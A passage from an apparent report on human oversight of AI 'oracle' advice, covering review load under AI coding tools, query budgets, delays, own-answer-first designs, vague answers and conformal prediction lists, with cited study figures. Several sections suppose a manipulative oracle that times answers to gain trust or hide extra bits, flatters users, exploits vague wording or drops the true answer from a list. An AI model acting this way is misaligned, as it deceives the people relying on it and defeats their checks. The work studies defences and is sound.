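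### What happened to review at one company without a cap

Software development offers better evidence on what happens when AI output grows faster than people's capacity to check it. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it takes effect. These reviewers are in much the same position as the pharmacist, although a coding tool is not an oracle.

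*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on their use. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimated the tools' effect by measuring how each developer's output changed after adoption and subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

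Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, but the size is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The review figures are simple company-wide trends, so they can't prove that AI caused the changes in review, though the timing fits.

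| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The capacity calculation predicts this, since each person had time for only a certain amount of real checking and either approved the extra work without it or left it to a machine.

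These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output a cap would have given up. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 39 received a written comment. By the end, there were 310, of which about 65 received one. To keep the share at 39% with the same reviewers, the company would have had to stop at about 167 pull requests, losing nearly half of its output, and 61% would still have gone through without a written comment. A company with an output target would have a clear reason not to do this.

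It is less clear that this hurt the company. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than to submit a new feature.

The merge rate is nearly useless as a measure of quality here, because lenient reviewers keep it up by letting bad changes through. Reversals are better evidence, since they happen after review. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and many faults take longer to surface or get patched instead. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out slower damage such as security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain.

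The flat reversal rate could also mean that the missing comments had never caught many serious faults, or that the AI reviewers caught those faults just as well. Either explanation would weaken the case for a cap at this company, but would offer little reassurance about rare deliberate errors, because one sabotaged change among 196,212 would have almost no effect on the reversal rate.

In the months after the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. This also suggests that reviewers weren't simply approving AI code without checking it. Scrutiny decreased across the company as the volume of pull requests grew, and by April 2026 AI had written around 90% of them.

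### Ways around a budget

People who may ask only 40 questions will ask bigger ones. A doctor can ask for a treatment plan for the whole ward instead of asking whether one patient should switch drugs. The plan counts as one question but takes an afternoon to check. The hearts in CS50's chatbot, the Duck, likewise limit how many replies a student gets, while the chatbot's instructions govern what each reply contains. In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that 22% of about 10 million replies contained blocks of code, although the instructions told the Duck not to write students' solutions for them. Not every block was a solution, but some were close to one. Operators could set the budget in minutes of checking and subtract the time needed to check each answer. Somebody would then have to estimate that time, probably before seeing the answer.

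People can also save their questions for the moments that matter most. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulates chess games in which a weak program may consult a much stronger one a limited number of times. Without help, the weak program scores an average of 0.51 points per game. One well-timed consultation raises this to 0.66, or to 0.71 with a better method for choosing the moment. Two consultations raise it to 0.82.

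A small query budget can preserve much of an honest oracle's value, but it can also leave a manipulative oracle with most of its influence if the few answers come at decisive moments. The simulation probably overstates both effects for people, who don't have an algorithm to tell them which moments are decisive. Still, a hospital that saves its questions for its hardest cases will be consulting the oracle where its staff are least able to judge the answers.

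Another way around the limit is to use a system that has none. CS50 treats using ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools for coursework as academic dishonesty unless a course explicitly allows it. Such a rule can hold in an institution that can punish people, though it is hard to enforce when students can use these tools on their phones. Even within CS50, students seem to have moved to a less supervised channel. They asked an average of 0.89 questions each on the discussion forum in autumn 2022 and 0.28 a year later, when the Duck was fully available in private chat. Liu and colleagues suspect that the chat replaced the forum. If so, many questions moved from a place where staff could correct the answers to one where nobody else saw them.

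A budget can even discourage checking. The tips that accompany the ten-second rule in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* advise students to verify answers by asking follow-up questions. Without a budget, this takes only time. Under a budget of 40, two follow-ups per answer would leave the hospital with 13 original questions a day, and staff who want more will skip the follow-ups. Operators can exempt follow-ups from the budget, but an oracle that is trying to mislead people would then get unlimited chances to defend its answer.

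The most serious objection is that a budget gives people time to check answers but doesn't make them do it. If the pharmacist approves each of her 40 answers after a minute, she finishes in 40 minutes, with more than seven hours to spare and 360 questions still in the queue. Her manager would naturally raise the limit or give her other work. To prevent this, the hospital could release each new question only after someone has recorded a check of an earlier answer. But an approval without comment would also count as a recorded check, so the hospital would have to require something that takes work to produce, such as the pharmacist's own calculation of the dose.

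## Late answers: waiting times and answers held back until the person has decided

A query budget gives the pharmacist time to check each answer, but she may not spend it checking. Delays are meant to make her do so. They are a type of cognitive forcing function, the term human-computer interaction researchers use for designs that interrupt a person's quick acceptance of advice so that she has to think before going on. The idea is older than AI advice, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace it to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

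Where a designer puts the delay depends on what the pharmacist is meant to do during it. If the answer arrives only after a wait, she can use the wait to think about the question and what a good answer would look like. If the answer arrives at once but the "accept" button stays locked for a few minutes, she can reread the answer and look for faults. The strictest arrangement, own answer first, hides the system's answer until she has recorded her own. This is partly meant to reduce anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have already seen.

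All these delays address inattention, but they don't make a slanted report any less slanted. Asking the pharmacist for her own answer first offers some protection against manipulation, because it records what she believed before the oracle could influence her. The hospital can then count how often the oracle led her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Waiting ten minutes on each of 40 questions also takes up 400 of the pharmacist's 480 minutes. She can do other work during the wait and lose almost no time, but then she isn't thinking about the question. Some users can't wait at all. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of emergency-room doctors, who need AI assistance that makes their decisions faster as well as more accurate.

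### Waiting for the answer

The best evidence for simply making people wait comes from Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They argue that a fast response suits a word processor, but a slower one may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, describes the experiments, which he ran online and in person. People did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm whose response time he varied. When responses were slow, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants often said they had used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm were each arriving at an estimate, and to compare the two.

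This is what a wait is supposed to achieve. But the task made it easy, since anyone can form their own estimate from a picture in a few seconds, while the pharmacist can't work out which blood thinner is safer from the question alone.

The phrase "somewhat less" also matters, because the main purpose of the delay is to stop wrong answers. In the hypothetical year described earlier, the hospital's staff accepted 890 of the oracle's 950 right answers and 45 of its 50 wrong ones. Suppose a delay led them to accept 910 right answers and 40 wrong ones. They would replace 20 fewer right answers with their own, and since one in ten of their replacements was wrong, this would prevent two errors. Rejecting five more wrong answers would prevent up to five more errors. The second change is a quarter of the size of the first but prevents more than twice as many errors.

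Other experiments suggest that people often treat the wait as evidence about the answer. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total, reported in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In most of them, participants imagined a job such as forecasting sales, and read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause". They rated slow predictions from the colleague as more accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from the algorithm as less accurate.

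The explanation seems to be how hard people think the task is. In one study, about 81% considered sales forecasting difficult for a human and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. A slow colleague therefore seems careful, while a slow algorithm seems to be working poorly on an easy task. On a seven-point scale, slowness raised the colleague's average accuracy rating from 3.34 to 4.85 and lowered the algorithm's from 4.91 to 4.69. The drop for the algorithm was small, and it was not statistically significant in two later studies with 100 people each.

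The difference in ratings was larger when people judged a series of football predictions. Those who read that every prediction had come slowly rated them 0.44 points lower than the other group did at the first match and 0.78 points lower at the twelfth. In the last study, 200 people each chose three predictions from a list and earned five pence for every one that came true. The list stated how long the algorithm had taken over each prediction, roughly one to three seconds for fast ones and 11 to 13 for slow ones. Efendić and colleagues had assigned these times at random, so they contained no information about who would win, but participants still chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about English football, than among British participants.

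People who can't judge a prediction on its merits apparently rely on other clues, and speed is easy to notice. This is a problem for delays, because a hospital consults an oracle on the questions its staff know least about.

In another of the studies, participants said they would be more likely to disregard a slow prediction and ask a colleague instead. They were reacting to the speed and not to any fault in the prediction, although asking a colleague is the kind of checking a delay is meant to encourage. Suppose a delay makes the hospital's staff 5 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Over 1,000 answers, they would reject about 48 more right ones and two or three more wrong ones. If a tenth of their replacements for the right answers are wrong, the delay adds nearly five errors and prevents two or three.

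The participants in these studies only read about response times. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested actual delays by giving 240 Americans a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o and delaying the start of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as finding what was missing from a memo comparing a promotion with a new job. They could consult the chatbot as often as they liked before submitting their own text.

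The delay had no detectable effect on participants' behavior. They sent about as many prompts and copied and pasted about as often with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second one. The delay did change what they thought of the replies, although the same model wrote all of them.

| Delay | Noticed a delay | Average rating for thoughtfulness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66% | 6.09 |
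| 20 seconds | 82% | 6.11 |

Participants also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, though the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. Trustworthiness ratings were similar across the groups.

Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. Forty-three took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five, all of whom had waited 9 seconds, said they used the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning the next question. Twelve said they had changed how they worked. Some of them double-checked the output, but others put more into each prompt or asked fewer questions to avoid another wait.

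A delay can therefore make an answer look better without causing anyone to examine it. The experiment doesn't show whether the delay led people to accept more mistakes, because most of the tasks had no single right answer and nobody scored the submissions for errors. But if the pharmacist thinks the oracle spent ten minutes on her question, she has one more reason to believe its answer, even though the hospital added the delay to make her more careful.

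Expectations about difficulty could explain why slowness hurt the algorithm in one set of experiments and helped the chatbot in the other. When Efendić and colleagues told participants that a prediction was very difficult and rested on only one or two pieces of information, slow predictions got higher accuracy ratings than fast ones. People may think career advice is harder for a machine than a sales forecast is. They have also had time to get used to AI models taking longer on difficult questions. An oracle would mostly get difficult questions, so a delay would more likely raise its standing than lower it.

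A manipulative oracle could exploit this if it controlled its own timing. It could pause before the answers that would most advance its goals if people believed them, and give the rest quickly. The timing would also let it send more information than its operators intended. With 32 distinguishable delays to choose from, a yes-or-no oracle could convey up to six bits instead of one. Operators can prevent both by releasing every answer at a fixed interval after the question. They should also tell readers that the interval is fixed, so that nobody mistakes it for thinking time. Tan and colleagues similarly want designers to be open about deliberate delays, since users can't tell how long the system needed.

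### Waiting before accepting

When the system shows its answer but locks the "accept" button, the pharmacist can use the wait to compare the answer with her patients' records, which is hard to do before she has seen it. But the answer has already influenced her, and she may spend the time looking for reasons to agree.

Research on computer security offers some support for this design. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when interface features temporarily blocked a risky action. The paper also cites evidence that people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, and that changing its appearance slows this down but does not stop it. The pharmacist would see the locked button 40 times a day, or about 10,000 times a year, whereas a computer user sees a serious security warning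 only occasionally.

A lock can require people to do some work as well as wait. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. In one, the system analysed several pages of product reviews for a productivity app, and one of the six steps in its plan was wrong. The draft repeated the mistake. The 214 participants read the plan and the draft, said how ready they thought the work was, completed an exercise, and then gave a final judgment with written feedback.

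One group had to pick a step of the plan and work out what the AI must have assumed to include it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

The exercise about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Doing both exercises may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

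The difference makes some sense, because a reader has to compare the plan with the task to work out why a step is there, and a step that doesn't belong will stand out. A reader who asks what would happen if a critical step failed already assumes that the step belongs. Neither question points directly at a missing step, which was the planted error in one of the tasks. The pharmacist found the same kind of error, as the oracle had left out a check of her patients' kidneys.

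The experiment's conditions favored the exercises in two ways. Participants had all the source material in front of them, so they could find every error by reading, and they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. The exercises also had no right or wrong answers, and participants could complete the one about assumptions by choosing from a list. People may take such a question seriously over five tasks with a bonus at stake, but they seem less likely to do so the four-hundredth time.

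Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied manipulation, a rare topic in research on forcing functions. They built a browser tool that reads a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about "dark patterns", tactics that steer people against their own interests. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to use these tactics, including flattering users and favouring certain brands. Some participants were briefed on the tactics beforehand, while others got a warning whenever the tool detected one. Half of each group also had to write a response. A control group got no help.

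| Condition | Share of manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning at the time had a statistically significant effect. The written response seems to have made it worse, but with around 30 people per group, the difference between 53.7% and 63.0% could easily be due to chance. The safer reading is that nobody has yet shown the extra effort helps against a manipulative chatbot.

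Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted tactics. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. The plain warning worked because separate software detected the tactics. A delay without such software would leave detection to the readers, who were bad at it. A tool trained to spot flattery and brand favouritism might also miss an oracle that misled its readers by choosing among true statements.

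### Recording an answer first

When the oracle holds back its answer until the pharmacist has given her own, she compares the two answers instead of judging whether the oracle's looks right, which is difficult when its answer is impressive. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the difference shows her what to check.

This can save a lot of checking. If, as before, she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the oracle on 95%, with independent errors, they disagree on 230 questions in 1,000. She is wrong on 190 of these and the oracle on 40. On another ten questions they give the same wrong answer, so nothing alerts her. How many errors remain depends on how she handles the disagreements.

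| When they disagree, she | Errors in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| checks fully and takes the right answer | 10 |
| always takes the oracle's answer | 50 |
| keeps her own answer half the time, at random | 125 |
| always keeps her own answer | 200 |

If a full check takes 12 minutes, checking the 230 disagreements takes 46 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 1,000 answers. She also has to come up with 1,000 answers of her own, so the arrangement saves time only if these take her less than about nine minutes each on average. It also misses the ten errors that she and the oracle share.

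But the table also shows that the hospital can end up with more errors than if she had simply deferred to the oracle. This happens if writing down an answer makes her more attached to it and she defends it without checking. A measure meant to reduce overreliance would then have caused underreliance. If she instead defers whenever they disagree, recording her own answer changes only how long the work takes.

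The calculation assumes that the pharmacist and the oracle make errors independently, which is optimistic because both may have learned from the same flawed trial. If she is right on only half of the oracle's 50 errors, instead of 80%, checking the disagreements catches only 25 of them. The method also works best when answers are easy to compare. Two treatment plans for the same ward will always differ somewhere, and the pharmacist would have to decide which differences matter.

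Where manipulation is a concern, the oracle must not see the person's written answer. If it did, it could agree with her when she was wrong and argue against her only when she was right. Flattery succeeded in the experiment with the browser tool, which suggests that people would rarely object to the agreement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the standard experiment on forcing functions. Designs that withheld information, or made people commit to a judgment before they saw the AI's recommendation, reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. The more a design reduced overreliance, the less people liked it, and they often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. This gives users a reason to switch them off when they can.

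Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on average, forcing benefited people with a high need for cognition more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this personality trait as a person's willingness to take on demanding mental work that nobody requires of them. The finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on forcing, because people who enjoy thinking would presumably have checked some of the answers anyway, while those who accept answers without thinking benefit less. People still decide how much thought to put into an answer that the interface makes them type.

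In related work on teaching, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had novice programmers explain their reasoning step by step before an AI system gave them code. This kept them engaged and stopped them from copying passively. The method suits beginners' exercises because the student can make a reasonable attempt and then see whether the code does what she expected.

Decisions about psychiatric patients are a much harder case. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* recommended research on forcing strategies for psychiatrists, noting that nobody had explored how such strategies would affect their decisions. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition...*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) later tested three forcing designs with 373 participants, who used AI recommendations to judge the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Poonsiriwong and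 colleagues report that none of the designs reduced the bias from the recommendations, and that the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

The type of question probably contributed to this. A careful reader can find a wrong step in a plan by comparing it with the task, but she can't tell from a patient's file whether he will attack someone next week. If she thinks for longer, she still has the same inconclusive evidence. Her own first answer may also contain the same prejudice as the AI's, so no disagreement would alert her to it.

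Forcing functions may even backfire. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites research in which they made automation bias worse, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Doctors who get too many prompts learn to dismiss them all, including the important ones.

### What has to happen during the delay

A delay stops a wrong answer only if the reader spends the time on the question, can find the error, and acts on what she finds. If these have probabilities u, a and r, each given the ones before it, the delay stops a share u × a × r of the wrong answers she would otherwise have accepted. With u at 60%, a at 50% and r at 90%, that is 27%. A longer wait can raise u and a somewhat, but not enough to make the delay useful if either is close to zero.

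A wait alone mostly fails to get readers to use the time productively. In the experiment with GPT-4o, 4% of those who noticed the delay described using it productively. The question was open-ended, so others may have done so without mentioning it, but if 4% is roughly right, even a perfectly informed group of readers would have caught at most 4% more errors. People in the visual recognition experiments seem to have done much better, where the task invited them to make a guess while they waited. A designer who wants the same effect elsewhere should give readers something specific to do. Tan and colleagues suggest asking readers during the pause what they would expect the answer to include. This is similar to having readers give their own answer first and takes far less effort, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces overreliance.

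The violence-risk study looks like a failure of the second kind, since its participants had to give a judgment but had little to base it on. In such cases a delay can't replace expertise or evidence. The hospital would do better to spend the pharmacist's time on a blood test than on a second reading of the oracle's report. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while people who trusted their own abilities kept scrutinising what it produced. As oracles improve, readers will have good reasons to trust them more and scrutinise them less.

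Motivation affects all three probabilities, and most experiments can't show much about how it holds up over time, because their participants work for an hour or less, sometimes with a bonus for doing well. In the hospital, the pharmacist learns within weeks that the oracle is right far more often than she is. She then has little reason to work hard on her own answer when she can get a better one by pressing the button. She can type "no change" every time, or paste the question into a different chatbot and submit its reply as her own.

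Asking the pharmacist for her own answer first at least lets the hospital see whether she is still trying, which a timer does not. Whenever the hospital learns the true answer to a question, it can score her first answer as well as the oracle's. If her accuracy on yes-or-no questions drifts from 80% towards 50%, she has probably stopped trying. At 50%, she disagrees with the oracle on half of all questions whether or not it is right, so her disagreement no longer helps the hospital find the errors. If it checked the 500 answers in 1,000 that she disagreed with, it would find about 25 of the oracle's 50 mistakes, the same as if it had chosen 500 at random.

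## Ambiguous and partial answers that leave the person to interpret

A pharmacist who has stopped trying can type "no change" as her own answer and then accept the oracle's, because the oracle's answer is complete. If the answer is partial or ambiguous, she has to do some work on it before she has anything to accept.

The way the designer leaves an answer open determines how much work the person has to do, and what kind. Suppose a patient who takes several drugs develops a rash, and the hospital asks the oracle which drug is causing it.

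| Form of answer | What the oracle returns | What the pharmacist has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "One of the newer medicines may be contributing." | Decide what the sentence means |
| Several candidates | "The antibiotic, the gout drug or the epilepsy drug." | Choose among them |
| Evidence without a verdict | For each drug, the facts that point towards it and away from it | Weigh the facts and reach a conclusion |
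| A hint | "Compare the date of the rash with the drug chart." | Work out the rest |

Designers have mostly proposed ambiguous and partial answers to stop people from accepting answers without thinking. They offer less protection against manipulation, because an oracle with aims of its own could still choose the wording, evidence or hint that served those aims.

### Vague wording

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested vague wording on 148 of Do and Geyer's colleagues at IBM. Each participant read four short biographies, written by ChatGPT, of people almost none of the participants had heard of. On average, 43% of the individual claims in these biographies were wrong.

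Do and Geyer showed one group the original text, another the text with the doubtful parts highlighted, and another the text with the reliable parts highlighted. A fourth group saw the text with the doubtful parts cut and the gaps marked. A fifth saw it with the doubtful parts made vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia page to check.

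| Version of the text | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Perceived correctness (out of 5) | Opened the source | Judged the statement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 58% | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 37% | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 60% | 78% |
| Doubtful parts cut | 3.87 | 3.77 | 59% | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 56% | 90% |

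Cutting the doubtful parts or making them vague raised trust and perceived correctness compared with the other three versions. Ratings for relevance, conciseness, completeness and coherence did not differ significantly. Readers apparently didn't mind the missing detail, perhaps because they knew too little about the subjects to notice.

The extra trust was justified here because the altered biographies were more accurate than the originals. Human annotators had identified the false facts, and the researchers had corrected the vague sentences by hand. A working system would have to estimate which facts were doubtful, so it would make some true facts vague and leave some false ones specific. Readers who had come to trust the text might then be less likely to question those false facts.

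There is no sign that vagueness made people check, since readers of the vague version opened the source about as often as readers of the original. They judged the statements better than the group that saw the doubtful parts highlighted, but their lead over readers of the original was not statistically significant. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight, so they don't apply to the hospital.

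Vague answers are also hard to score. In a story from Herodotus, the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and lost his own empire. The prophecy would have come true whichever side lost, and Croesus chose the meaning he wanted. Similarly, a pharmacist who already suspects the antibiotic will probably read "one of the newer medicines" as the antibiotic. If she is wrong, nobody can show that the oracle was wrong too, which would help an oracle that meant to mislead her.

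"In the 1950s" is different because it is imprecise but has a definite meaning. It is true if the move happened in any of those ten years, so people can score it. They have to penalise wide ranges, or the oracle will always answer "in the twentieth century". But if they divide the credit for a correct answer by the number of years it covers, the oracle will never give a range. Its expected credit for a range is the average probability of the years in it, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely year.

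A fixed penalty for each extra year in the answer's range works better. Suppose the oracle assigns a 30% probability to 1950 and 95% to the 1950s, a correct answer scores 1, and each extra year subtracts 0.01 whether or not the answer is correct. The expected score is 0.30 for the exact year, 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86 for the decade and about 0.01 for the century, so the oracle names the decade. The operators still have to decide how large the penalty should be, which depends on what the reader needs the date for.

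### Several candidate answers

"In the 1950s" amounts to a list of ten candidate years. A prediction set is a list of this kind, built to contain the true answer with a stated probability. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any system that gives each possible answer a score. If the hospital is willing to let the list miss the right drug 10% of the time, it can proceed as follows:

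1. The staff collect 99 past rashes whose cause they later established, leaving out any that the system learned from.
2. For each rash, they subtract from 1 the probability that the system gave to the true cause. If it gave the right drug 70%, the score is 0.30. A score near 1 means that the system was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general rule for n cases and an allowed error rate α is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.
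4. For a new patient, they list every drug with a score of at most 0.85, which means every drug that the system considers at least 15% likely.

If the system gives the antibiotic 55%, the gout drug 25%, the epilepsy drug 16% and the painkiller 4%, the list contains the first three. If it gives the antibiotic 93%, the list contains only the antibiotic. A longer list therefore means the system is less certain.

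The method works because, if the new rash is like the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 old scores. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the true cause is on the list. This holds even if the system's own probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor system produces longer lists.

The 90% is an average over all questions. If the list contains the true cause in 98% of easy cases and 58% of hard ones, and a fifth of cases are hard, the average is still 90%. With only 99 past cases, the true rate also depends on which ones the staff happened to collect. A formula in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) implies that it will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

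A more serious limitation for a restricted oracle is that new cases must resemble the old ones. An oracle that behaved well on the 99 past cases and then changed its behavior would break this condition. It could keep the true cause off the list just by giving it 14%.

### Choosing inside the list or outside it

Straitouri and colleagues proposed requiring experts to choose from an AI system's list of possible answers. People who get advice from an AI system ordinarily have to work out when to trust it, and they are bad at this. Experts who must choose from the list don't need that skill. The designer can shorten the list to make the choice easier or lengthen it to miss the true answer less often. In simulations that used statistical models in place of human experts, this requirement cut errors by about 80%.

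Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested the idea on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgments about noisy pictures of things such as chairs, bears and trucks. On their own, people were right 76% of the time and the classifier about 85%. At every competitive setting of the error rate, participants who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also pick "Other" and name something else.

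For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 lists lack the true answer, and a person allowed to choose answers outside the list gets 30 of these cases right. But she also goes outside the list in 5% of the 900 cases where it contains the true answer. If she would otherwise have chosen correctly in those 45 cases, she ends up with 15 fewer correct answers than if she had been restricted to the lists.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result in a similar way, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) repeats the explanation. When people could choose answers outside the list, they gave correct answers when the list omitted the true answer less often than they gave wrong answers when the list included it. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because some of those wrong answers were on the list, and people who must choose from the list make that mistake too.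 The difference in overall accuracy is the better evidence.

Someone who must choose from the list is certain to be wrong whenever the true answer is missing, even if she would have found it herself. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. Under their main assumption, its average rate is

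H = P(the person is right alone, and the true answer is not on the list).

The assumption is that a person who would choose the right answer from a longer list would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the hospital could estimate H from answers that staff gave without help, before anyone used the system. Nobody can verify the assumption directly. An experiment can check a weaker version, but that version gives only upper and lower bounds on the harm.

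Suppose the pharmacist answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without help, and the lists omit the true answer in 100 cases, independently of her own errors. She would have answered 80 of those 100 correctly alone, but with the lists she gets all 100 wrong. Of the 200 questions she used to get wrong, 180 now come with a list that includes the true answer, and we can suppose she gets 140 of these right. Her total rises from 800 to 860, but 80 patients get a wrong answer when she alone would have given them the right one.

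The hospital could allow the lists to miss only 20 answers. This would reduce the number of patients harmed to 16, but the lists would be longer and help her less. If they corrected only 60 of her old errors, her total would be 844. Straitouri and colleagues confirm this trade-off between accuracy and harm using data from two experiments with people. Their method lets a designer set a maximum level of harm and then look for the most accurate system within that limit.

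Lists of candidates are already used for questions much like the one about the rash. The same paper describes a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions from a patient's history and photographs. The paper cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which doctors and nurses using the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

Requiring people to choose from the system's list can be reasonable when the system is honest, but it is a bad safeguard against a manipulative oracle because the pharmacist can no longer reject the oracle's answer when she has good reason to. In their original proposal, Straitouri and colleagues point out that experts should still be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. But the pharmacist might not recognise the circumstances as extreme, because a list that omits the correct drug looks like any other. The hospital could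 let her choose a drug outside the list if she gives a reason, and record how often she is right. This would reduce accuracy somewhat on average, but the hospital would learn whether these exceptions were worth allowing.

### Do lists make people think?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, let people choose freely. In a preregistered experiment, 450 people recognised objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They got either no help, a list of the system's three likeliest answers, or a conformal list whose length varied. Both kinds of list contained the true answer about equally often, and the researchers told participants how often.

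People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three-item lists on all three tasks. On the emotions task, for example, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. Conformal lists had no consistent effect on speed.

Participants also chose from the lists about as often as the lists contained the true answer. On the emotions task, both figures were 92%. This doesn't mean participants knew when to ignore a list, because someone who ignored a random 8% of the lists would also choose from them 92% of the time.

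The lists helped most when they contained only one answer. This complicates the argument that they make people think, since a single answer leaves nothing to choose between. The conformal lists averaged 1.7 to 2.5 items, so many offered little or no choice. A hospital that adopted them would probably get better decisions, but partly because its staff would be accepting single answers when the system was confident. On those questions, the pharmacist would again be given one answer that she could accept without checking.

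A list of several answers gives her something to do, but it isn't obvious what. The antibiotic and the gout drug could both be on it because the system gives them probabilities of 80% and 16%, or 45% each. If stopping the antibiotic is dangerous, she needs to know which. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) contrasts lists with calibrated probabilities, which match how often each answer is right. She can use probabilities to weigh the risk of each mistake, but the best decision is underdefined if she has only a list, because it leaves out some of the information she needs.

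But she may know that the patient stopped taking the gout drug a month before the rash, in which case she can cross it off the list. A list is most useful in a case like this, because the system suggests possibilities she might have missed and she can add a fact it lacked. The benefit also depends on the system being weak where she is strong. Cresswell and colleagues found that the system's poor performance on certain objects, such as batteries and blankets, tended to make people perform worse on them too.

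### Evidence without a verdict

The oracle could also give only the evidence, without ranking the candidates or stating a conclusion. Tim Miller (2023) argued for this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. A person names a possible answer, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The pharmacist asks about the gout drug and learns that the rash began in the second week of treatment, which fits, but that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. She can then ask the same about the antibiotic.

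Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI*. They measured each piece of evidence e for a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence,

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

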